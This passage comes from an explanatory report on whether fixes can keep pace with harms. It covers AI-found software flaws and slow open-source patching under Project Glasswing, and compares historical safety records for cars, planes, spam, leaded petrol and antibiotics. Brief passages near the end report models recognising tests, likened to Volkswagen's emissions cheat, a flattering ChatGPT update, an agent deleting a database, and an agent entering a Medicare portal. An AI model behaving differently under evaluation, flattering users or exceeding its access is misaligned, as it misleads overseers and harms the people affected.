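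Because someone may get past screening, Toner also suggests measures for responding to an outbreak, including better monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against natural pandemics as well.

The United States has had a national programme to track viruses in sewage since September 2020. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), uses COVID-19 to identify failures in disease monitoring, and treats an always-ready system as something the country has yet to build.

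Stockpiles were a weakness in that pandemic. In March 2020, American health officials said the national reserve held about 1% of the masks the country would need if the disease spread widely. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, an mRNA vaccine, in December 2020, almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days. But in August 2025, the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

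A vaccine against a new pathogen can't be ready before anyone has seen the pathogen, however long the buffer is. But masks and monitoring work against many diseases, so governments can pay for them without waiting for a warning about a particular model. A mask factory that takes two years to build can still be ready within an eight-month buffer if construction starts early enough before the buffer begins.

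## Can software be repaired as fast as AI finds its flaws?

Software defenders can use a warning period to remove the weakness itself, whereas masks and disease monitoring limit the damage once an outbreak has begun. If defenders repair a flaw before an attacker finds it, nobody can use it against them.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Companies that look after their own code now also repair it faster, but repair lags far behind in the free programs, often maintained by volunteers, that much of the internet depends on. By November 2026, the maintainers of those programs had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

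### From a flaw to a fix

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what they shouldn't be able to, such as log in without a password. Finding it protects nobody until four more things happen:

1. Someone confirms the flaw by reproducing it, and judges how much damage an attacker could do.
2. They report it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code.
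3. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it.
4. Everyone who runs the program installs the patch.

An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it at any point before the last step. Releasing a patch can even temporarily make anyone who hasn't updated easier to attack, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

For this reason, people who find flaws usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. These periods can be too short. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the rating agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

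AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than the steps that follow. On CyberGym, the test that Carlini describes, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### Why better tools may help attackers first

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure is the ratio of their costs. An attacker might need to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides invest more. For example, half a wall along a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

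They expect something similar with software. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, both at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so on average they have

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, attackers have on average 1.6 usable flaws that defenders have missed. If better tools let each side find five, the average rises to 2.5. If each side finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Growing investment on both sides therefore favours attackers until defenders have found half the flaws, and favours defenders after that.

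In this model a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. To account for slow repair, we can replace D in the formula with the number of flaws that defenders find and fix in time. The table shows how many usable flaws attackers then have.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
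| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining however good both sides' tools become.

The model also assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If everyone uses similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they fix those flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to win clearly if they can find most of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appear.

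New flaws keep appearing, some of them in AI products. In November 2026, researchers at the firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Developers had fixed the five that the researchers made public but had yet to fix many of those the researchers disclosed privately, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

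*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether attackers or defenders are ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says that results like Garfinkel and Dafoe's apply only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that spends nothing on defence would not gain the advantage those results describe for defenders.

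### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the largest public test of these ideas. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In the first month, these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

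Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to May 22:

| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 |
| Those it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
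| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and they had reviewed only 28% of the findings that looked serious. Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked because maintainers had asked for all findings. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, so more patches should follow. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written reports. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

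High or critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that figure presumably covers only the flaws that had been patched. On May 22, most of the 530 were still unpatched.

### Why Firefox was faster

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws Mozilla found but didn't fix, so the repair rate is unknown. Mozilla alone fixed more than three times as many flaws as all the maintainers in the May table combined, although the 271 may include less serious ones.

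Firefox is open source too, so that doesn't explain the difference. Mozilla employs people to work on the browser, and they were searching code they already knew. A volunteer who gets a report has to find free time, understand a stranger's account of the problem and agree on when to publish the details.

Companies that scan their own code have a similar advantage. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used another model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Large suppliers are also releasing more patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many as usual.

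Outsiders can't see most of this work. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public record leaves out the repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. The public figures therefore cover the part of Glasswing where repair is probably slowest.

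### The count in November

For open-source code, readers can compare the May figures with Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May 22 figures for flaws of every severity come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and from Anthropic's own update.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
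| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog has tripled, though optimists can point out that the share patched has doubled and that patches grew more than sixfold while possible flaws grew by 65%. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between the two dates, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already reported.

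The 90-day window no longer explains the shortfall. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true share of unpatched flaws could be lower if many of those early reports were duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, or if many patches went unnoticed.

Some reports in the backlog don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has judged 25 such reports so far. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. If only that proportion of the unchecked reports were real, maintainers would have patched about 24% of the real flaws rather than 12%, which is still well below the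 half that the adjusted model requires. Curl may also be unusual, because people have searched its code for flaws for many years.

Checking possible flaws is a bottleneck too. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It also launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. This gets the reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with confirmed serious reports.

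Money could help with this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but they don't pay for the time of the maintainer who still has to decide whether the patch is safe to release.

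### Disputed figures

The harshest assessment comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. That count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes. The totals also differed in September, when Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

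The ledger is probably the less complete of the two. VulnCheck has itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. An entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but maintainers usually publish an entry when a patch is ready. The 0.6% is also a misleading measure of maintainers' work, because most of the 37,966 findings never reached them. It is a fairer criticism of Glasswing as a whole, since a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue is no safer than one waiting for a maintainer.

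Garrity also notes that the ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second report of a flaw that Anthropic had already found, so the rise is more a sign of poor record-keeping than of other people finding the flaws.

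There is better evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. According to Garrity, maintainers had patched 18 of the findings in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. In one case, VulnCheck noted in June, the company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders often find the same flaws as each other, attackers with similar tools will probably find many of them too, which makes prompt repair more important.

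The severity ratings are a more serious problem. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of the code an attacker can reach. The outside firms that checked Anthropic's findings in May also downgraded many of them. Volunteers who stop other work for an urgent report and find a minor bug will probably be slower to open the next one.

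Anthropic's accuracy figure is also generous. The company reports that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, but this includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Finding those flaws may not make anyone safer.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also thought there was "something fishy about the data", because Anthropic reported many flaws but few patches and withheld the details.

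Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. Its ledger partly makes up for this by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding, so that anyone can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. This makes it hard to invent a discovery after the fact, but it doesn't show whether a secret finding is serious, or even real. AISI's tests are some evidence against Schneier's view of how the models compare, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. But those tests measure skill at breaking into networks, which is not quite the same as finding flaws in code.

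### How long can defenders keep their head start?

In the model, defenders do best when they have good tools and attackers don't. Anthropic tried to create that situation by withholding Mythos-class models from the public. In May, it thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of these models.

Anthropic has since widened access in stages. By October it had merged Glasswing with a programme for security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Vetted security teams can use its models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has also found a way to offer defenders the abilities of a later model, Mythos 5, without direct access to it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that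 the company introduced automatic misuse monitoring for business customers that does not retain their data.

These controls apply only to Anthropic's own models. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a head start that began in April was unlikely to last much beyond the end of the year. At 23 patches a week, maintainers of open-source code would fix around 700 flaws in seven months, but Anthropic alone has reported more than seven times that many.

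### Have attackers used the flaws?

So far there is little sign that attackers have used the flaws Anthropic found. Of the 442 catalogue entries that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two (0.45%). One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites and newsletters, and let people without an account read its database.

This suggests that publishing the flaws Glasswing found hasn't set off a wave of attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about AI and hacking in general. The 442 entries are only about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and they are flaws that a defender found and reported, so they wouldn't include one that an attacker found with a model and nobody else knew about. Investigators may also take months to discover that someone has exploited a flaw, and some break-ins are never discovered.

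VulnCheck treats the low figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that Anthropic and the maintainers dealt with the flaws in time. Distinguishing the two would require comparing these flaws with similar unreported ones, which are hard to study.

If attackers use only a few flaws in every thousand, it matters a lot which ones defenders fix first. Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 for sharing and patching flaws found by AI. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Fixing the likeliest targets first could reduce harm even if the backlog kept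 growing, though nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

### When patching causes the damage

Faster patching is also risky, because every patch changes software that people depend on, and a faulty patch can cause an outage without any attacker.

Concern about cybersecurity was growing in November 2026 after technology outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere, according to Matthews. The timing alone doesn't show that AI, or a rush to patch flaws AI found, caused any of the outages.

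Even a low failure rate matters more when suppliers release patches more often. If one patch in a thousand breaks something important, a supplier that releases five times as many patches will cause five times as many breakdowns, unless it or its customers test the patches better.

Testing takes time, however, and it is risky both to install an untested patch and to delay installing one. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster. That makes sense for a flaw that attackers are already using, but less so for a minor one in a system that controls flights. Anthropic also recommends older precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs. A hospital can adopt these without waiting for a volunteer to write a patch.

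## What happened to the harms of earlier technologies?

AI companies and volunteers have had only months to repair the flaws that AI finds in software. People have spent generations trying to make cars, planes and medicines safer, so the safety records of those technologies are much better evidence of whether fixes can keep up as a technology spreads.

Earlier technologies have a mixed record. Air travel became so much safer that total deaths fell even as traffic grew. Driving also became safer for most of a century, but American road deaths kept rising until 1972 because people drove so much more. Bulk spam declined while online fraud grew. Leaded petrol harmed children for decades before governments removed it, and antibiotics became much less effective against some bacteria. Language models' errors most resemble air and road crashes, while their misuse most resembles online fraud and antibiotic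 resistance.

### Cars

In 1909, about 45 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, the highest rate on record. By 2024 the rate had fallen to 1.19. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (US Federal Highway Administration, 2026) lists the rate and total deaths for every year.

| United States | 1925 | 1972 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (billions) | 122 | 1,260 | 3,294 |
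| Deaths per 100 million miles | 16.98 | 4.41 | 1.19 |
| Total deaths | 20,771 | 55,600 | 39,254 |

Road deaths per mile driven fell by 74% between 1925 and 1972, and by 73% between 1972 and 2024. Yet total deaths nearly tripled before 1972 and fell by 29% afterwards, because traffic grew tenfold in the first period but only 2.6-fold in the second. The death rate per mile fell by an average of 2.5% to 3% a year in both periods, and total deaths began to fall once mileage grew more slowly than that.

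The improvement was not automatic. The death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. Congress then passed two laws that let the federal government set safety standards for vehicles and roads. *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a history by the CDC, the US public health agency, lists the changes that followed. Manufacturers fitted seat belts, steering wheels that absorb energy and windscreens that resist shattering. Road builders added guardrails, better lighting, barriers between oncoming lanes and signposts that break away when a car hits them.

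Some of the decline in US traffic deaths was luck. Deaths fell by a sixth in 1974, when Congress lowered the speed limit to 55 miles an hour to save fuel during an oil shortage.

Some fixes did little until people used them. In 1981 only about 11% of Americans wore seat belts, although new cars had come with them since the 1960s. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and by 1997 use had reached 68%. The CDC reports that death rates fell by 13% to 46% where police could stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt. Annual deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by 39% from their 1982 level, to about 16,000. The likely reasons include tougher drink-driving laws, stricter policing and a higher drinking age, but Americans were also drinking less.

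Better vehicles explain only part of the decline in US road deaths per mile, which fell by 79% between 1958 and 2012. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that occupants of the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of death than those in the average vehicle of the late 1950s. If the 56% applied to all road deaths, other changes, including those in roads, driving habits and medical care, would have had to roughly halve the remaining risk.

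The car industry also provides a rare measure of how much companies do without being required to. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, separated safety equipment that manufacturers adopted voluntarily from equipment they added because of federal rules. The rules accounted for 63% of the net benefit between 1968 and 2019, and voluntary action accounted for the other 37%. NHTSA published the study and wrote the rules, so it had an interest in the result, but voluntary action still seems to have produced a large minority of the benefit.

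Whether the history of US road safety counts as a success depends on the measure. The CDC called it one of the great public health achievements of the twentieth century. Critics called it a failure because annual deaths had stopped falling in the early 1990s. Deaths rose from 41,508 in 1991 to 43,510 in 2005, although the rate per mile driven fell by almost a quarter.

Progress can also reverse. US traffic deaths rose by 19% between 2019 and 2021, and the rate per 100 million vehicle miles traveled rose from 1.11 to 1.38. NHTSA estimates that the rate was back down to 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, after 16 quarterly falls in a row.

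### Air travel

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures air safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his estimates:

| Period | Worldwide risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
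| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by about 7% a year, more than twice as fast as the risk on American roads. It fell faster than passenger numbers grew, from about 310 million in 1970 to 4.5 billion in 2019. Barnett's rates therefore imply that annual deaths fell, from about 890 in a year like 1970 to 330 in a year like 2019.

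The way the industry learns from accidents probably deserves much of the credit. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. Under international rules dating from 1951, the purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators recover the flight recorders, work out what happened and recommend changes. Regulators can then order every airline that flies the same type of aircraft to fix the fault.

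Airlines must report accidents, and also certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt. A crash in 1974 showed why near misses matter. A TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a national system that collects confidential reports from pilots and shares the lessons with the whole industry.

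Barnett also suggests other causes, such as collision-avoidance equipment and extensive training. His study mainly measures the trend, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

The gains are uneven. In the two safest groups of countries, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the remaining countries it was about 36 times higher, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million, even though it had halved there too.

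An industry can keep reducing the harm it measures while a new kind of harm does more damage. The series also leaves out deaths from the spread of COVID-19 on planes, which didn't fit its definition. Barnett and his co-author estimate separately that there were about 4,760 such deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, at least five times as many as accidents and attacks would have caused over those months at his latest rate. Most of the American victims were probably people who had caught the virus from passengers.

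### Worms, spam and fraud

In the early 2000s, worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites them as a harm that society reduced without restricting access to the technology. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. In 2004, for example, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default.

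Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about automated tools for finding flaws. Besides fuzzers, these include symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would make a program reach each part of its code. They ask why language models should need exceptional controls if society has already absorbed tools that far outperform people. One answer is that maintainers still have to patch the flaws these tools find. By November 2026, they had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the transition to language models may strain them more than earlier tools did.

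The other example is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Officials feared that police would be unable to read criminals' messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

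The history of encryption is a good warning against banning a tool because criminals might use it. It is less useful for forecasting harms from AI, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

Spam is the best-documented case. It made up about 90% of email from 2008 to 2010 and 75% in 2011, according to Quartz's *Spam has fallen to a 10-year low and is unlikely to make a comeback*. Quartz attributes the decline mostly to authorities and companies shutting down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Symantec figures in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) show that spam fell from a peak of 6 trillion messages a month to just below 1 trillion by 2012. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 45% of email in 2025, though it may count spam differently.

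Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought in about $200 million worldwide. They wrote that the cost would have been much higher if companies had not invested in filters, but cautioned that many proposed solutions ignored spammers' ability to adapt.

Criminals adapted to spam filters through business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment. The fraud needs only one convincing message, so a filter built to catch millions of identical emails may miss it. It cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. That is 15 times Rao and Reiley's estimate of the total revenue from spam, without adjusting for inflation.

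Phishing emails have changed too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) found that 6.7% of phishing emails built around a fake invoice in 2015 mainly asked the reader to make contact offline. By 2025 the share was 46.9%, and links were no longer the most common method. Scammers may have changed their approach because filters can check a link but not a phone call.

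Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. AI can't explain the whole increase, which began before chatbots were popular. Ross Anderson and colleagues found in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) that about half of all property crime had already moved online, and that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years even though it had fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

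### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Sales stopped in 1925, but resumed the next year after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban.

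Those deaths were sudden and easy to trace, and manufacturers made their plants safer. The harm to the public was harder to notice, because small amounts of lead from exhaust fumes damage children's brains over years, and no parent could tell that a child would otherwise have done slightly better at school. For decades much of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, who held that ordinary exposure was harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

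The first big push for unleaded petrol came partly from efforts to reduce smog. American manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters for this purpose in 1975, and lead ruins them. Regulators also cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol, citing its effects on health.

Americans' exposure to lead fell quickly once it was removed from everyday products. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (James Pirkle and colleagues, 1994) reports blood tests from a national health survey, in which the average level fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991, a drop of 78%. Most of the drop came from removing lead from petrol, and some from removing it from the solder in food cans.

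The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery. The damage lasted longer than the exposure. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

### Antibiotics

Unlike the other cases, in which a product became safer, antibiotics are a fix that became less effective. The American death rate from infectious disease was already falling when they arrived. Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999) found in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century* that it then fell especially fast, by 8.2% a year from 1938 to 1952. Doctors began to use sulfa drugs and penicillin widely in those years.

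But a drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. The bacteriologist Mary Barber tested samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, at a London hospital. She found that 14% resisted penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. Chemists developed methicillin to kill the resistant strains, but within about a year of its introduction British scientists had found bacteria that resisted it too.

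*Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria that resist methicillin became known as MRSA. A 2024 international study in *The Lancet* estimated that this resistance caused 57,200 deaths worldwide in 1990 and 130,000 in 2021. Antibiotics still save far more people than that, so resistance has reduced their benefit but not eliminated it.

Hospitals in England reduced MRSA bloodstream infections without a new drug. From 2001 they had to report every case, and the government later set a target for reducing them. Staff washed their hands more, screened patients and took more care with tubes inserted into veins. Reported cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to under 1,000 in 2012–13. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence for AI, since it works even when nobody can remove the hazard.

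### Which conditions made harm fall?

The five histories differ in how soon people could see the harm, whether someone identifiable could fix it, whether the hazard adapted to the fix, and how fast the underlying design changed.

| Hazard | Quick feedback | Known responsible party | Hazard stays the same | Slow-changing design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Rate fell for most of a century, total fell after 1972 |
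| Air crashes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Rate and total both fell |
| Spam and online fraud | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Bulk spam fell, fraud losses rose |
| Leaded petrol | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little change for 50 years, then a fast fall |
| Resistant bacteria | Yes | No | No | No | Drugs lost force, but hygiene helped |

Leaded petrol met three of the four conditions that help in fixing a harm. A few companies made the additive, lead didn't evolve, and the recipe hardly changed. It lacked quick feedback, and that alone seems to have delayed a fix by about half a century. Doctors noticed resistant bacteria within a few years, but none of the other three conditions held. Five cases can't show how much each condition matters, but these two suggest that lacking just one can delay a fix for decades and that quick feedback isn't enough by itself.

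**Feedback** about harms from language models ranges from very fast to almost absent. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users after four days, and a company notices at once when an agent deletes its database. Emotional dependence on a chatbot seems more like lead poisoning, because it can build up unnoticed, but there is no equivalent of a blood test to detect it.

Air travel also shows that feedback has to reach competitors. A developer that fixes a jailbreak without telling other developers is doing what United did in 1974. AI companies have begun to publish accounts of serious incidents, and California has required the largest developers to report some of them since January 2026. But when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, the company notified the Australian government through a general mailbox.

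A responsible party is easy to name when a closed model gives bad advice, even if courts haven't settled what its developer owes the victim. Naming one is much harder with phishing, or with an open-weight model that a stranger has modified. Car safety suggests that harms can be reduced even when responsibility is shared. Manufacturers, road builders and drivers all contributed to crashes, and governments regulated each of them. But the authorities could find these groups, while they often can't find online criminals.

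Misuse differs from error because the people behind it adapt to mitigations. A false statement about table salt doesn't change to get past a fact-checker, so each improvement in accuracy is likely to last. Fraudsters and jailbreakers do change their methods, and they share what works, much as bacteria exchange genes for resistance. Developers can respond far faster than doctors, because they can update a filter in days, while a new antibiotic takes many years to develop.

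It is harder to tell whether unwanted conduct by agents is declining, because newer models often recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen similarly admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas AI developers would mostly prefer their models not to notice tests. Measuring how agents behave in ordinary use may still be the remedy.

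Language models fall furthest short on the condition of **slow design**. Developers replace them every few months, so a lesson from one model may not apply to the next. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so each investigation makes thousands of later flights safer. Even an established aircraft became dangerous again when Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

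Fast replacement also helps safety improvements reach users sooner. Seat belts reached the whole American fleet only as people scrapped their old cars, but the developer of a closed model can give every user a safer version overnight.

Total harm also depends on how fast use grows. ChatGPT gained users so quickly that its failure rate had to fall by a third in under a year just to keep total harm from rising. Neither cars nor planes became safer nearly that fast. Software can improve that quickly. OpenAI reported that a single round of changes cut bad replies to people in crisis by 65%. User growth must also slow, because five more years at that pace would give ChatGPT more users than there are people, though the number of tasks each person gives to agents has no such limit.

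### Choosing the analogy

The history of earlier technologies can support either optimism or pessimism, depending on the example chosen. Flying became much safer, but lead went on causing harm for decades after its dangers were known. The choice of measure and period also matters within a single example. A chart of annual American road deaths that ends in 1972 shows a large rise, while a chart of deaths per mile driven shows a large fall.

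A less deliberate bias also arises because people tend to compare AI with technologies still in use, which are often the ones whose dangers somebody managed to reduce. Few people think of hydrogen-filled passenger airships, whose harms ended because people stopped flying in them. Choosing harms with good data creates a similar bias, which affects all five histories here. A government that counts road deaths every year has already decided that they matter, so harms with long official records are probably better managed than harms without them.

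Comparing specific harms is more useful than comparing whole technologies. The history of air travel offers some evidence about errors that a known company can investigate and fix, but little about extortion. Spam is a better guide to extortion, but an imperfect one because most spam was easy to recognise.

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology and founder of The Roots of Progress, argues that safety is an achievement of progress, as wealth is. People have always faced fire, famine and disease. Technology reduced many of those dangers and created others, such as boiler explosions and car crashes, which people then learned to reduce too. Crawford thinks supporters of AI should therefore acknowledge its risks and help to solve them. He also warns that excessive caution has held back nuclear power and delayed medical treatments.

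The road figures support his important point that safety takes work. American driving became more dangerous per mile in the early 1960s, while the country was getting richer and its technology was improving. Leaded petrol is a harder case for him, because people celebrated it as progress and it did harm for decades while the evidence against it slowly accumulated.

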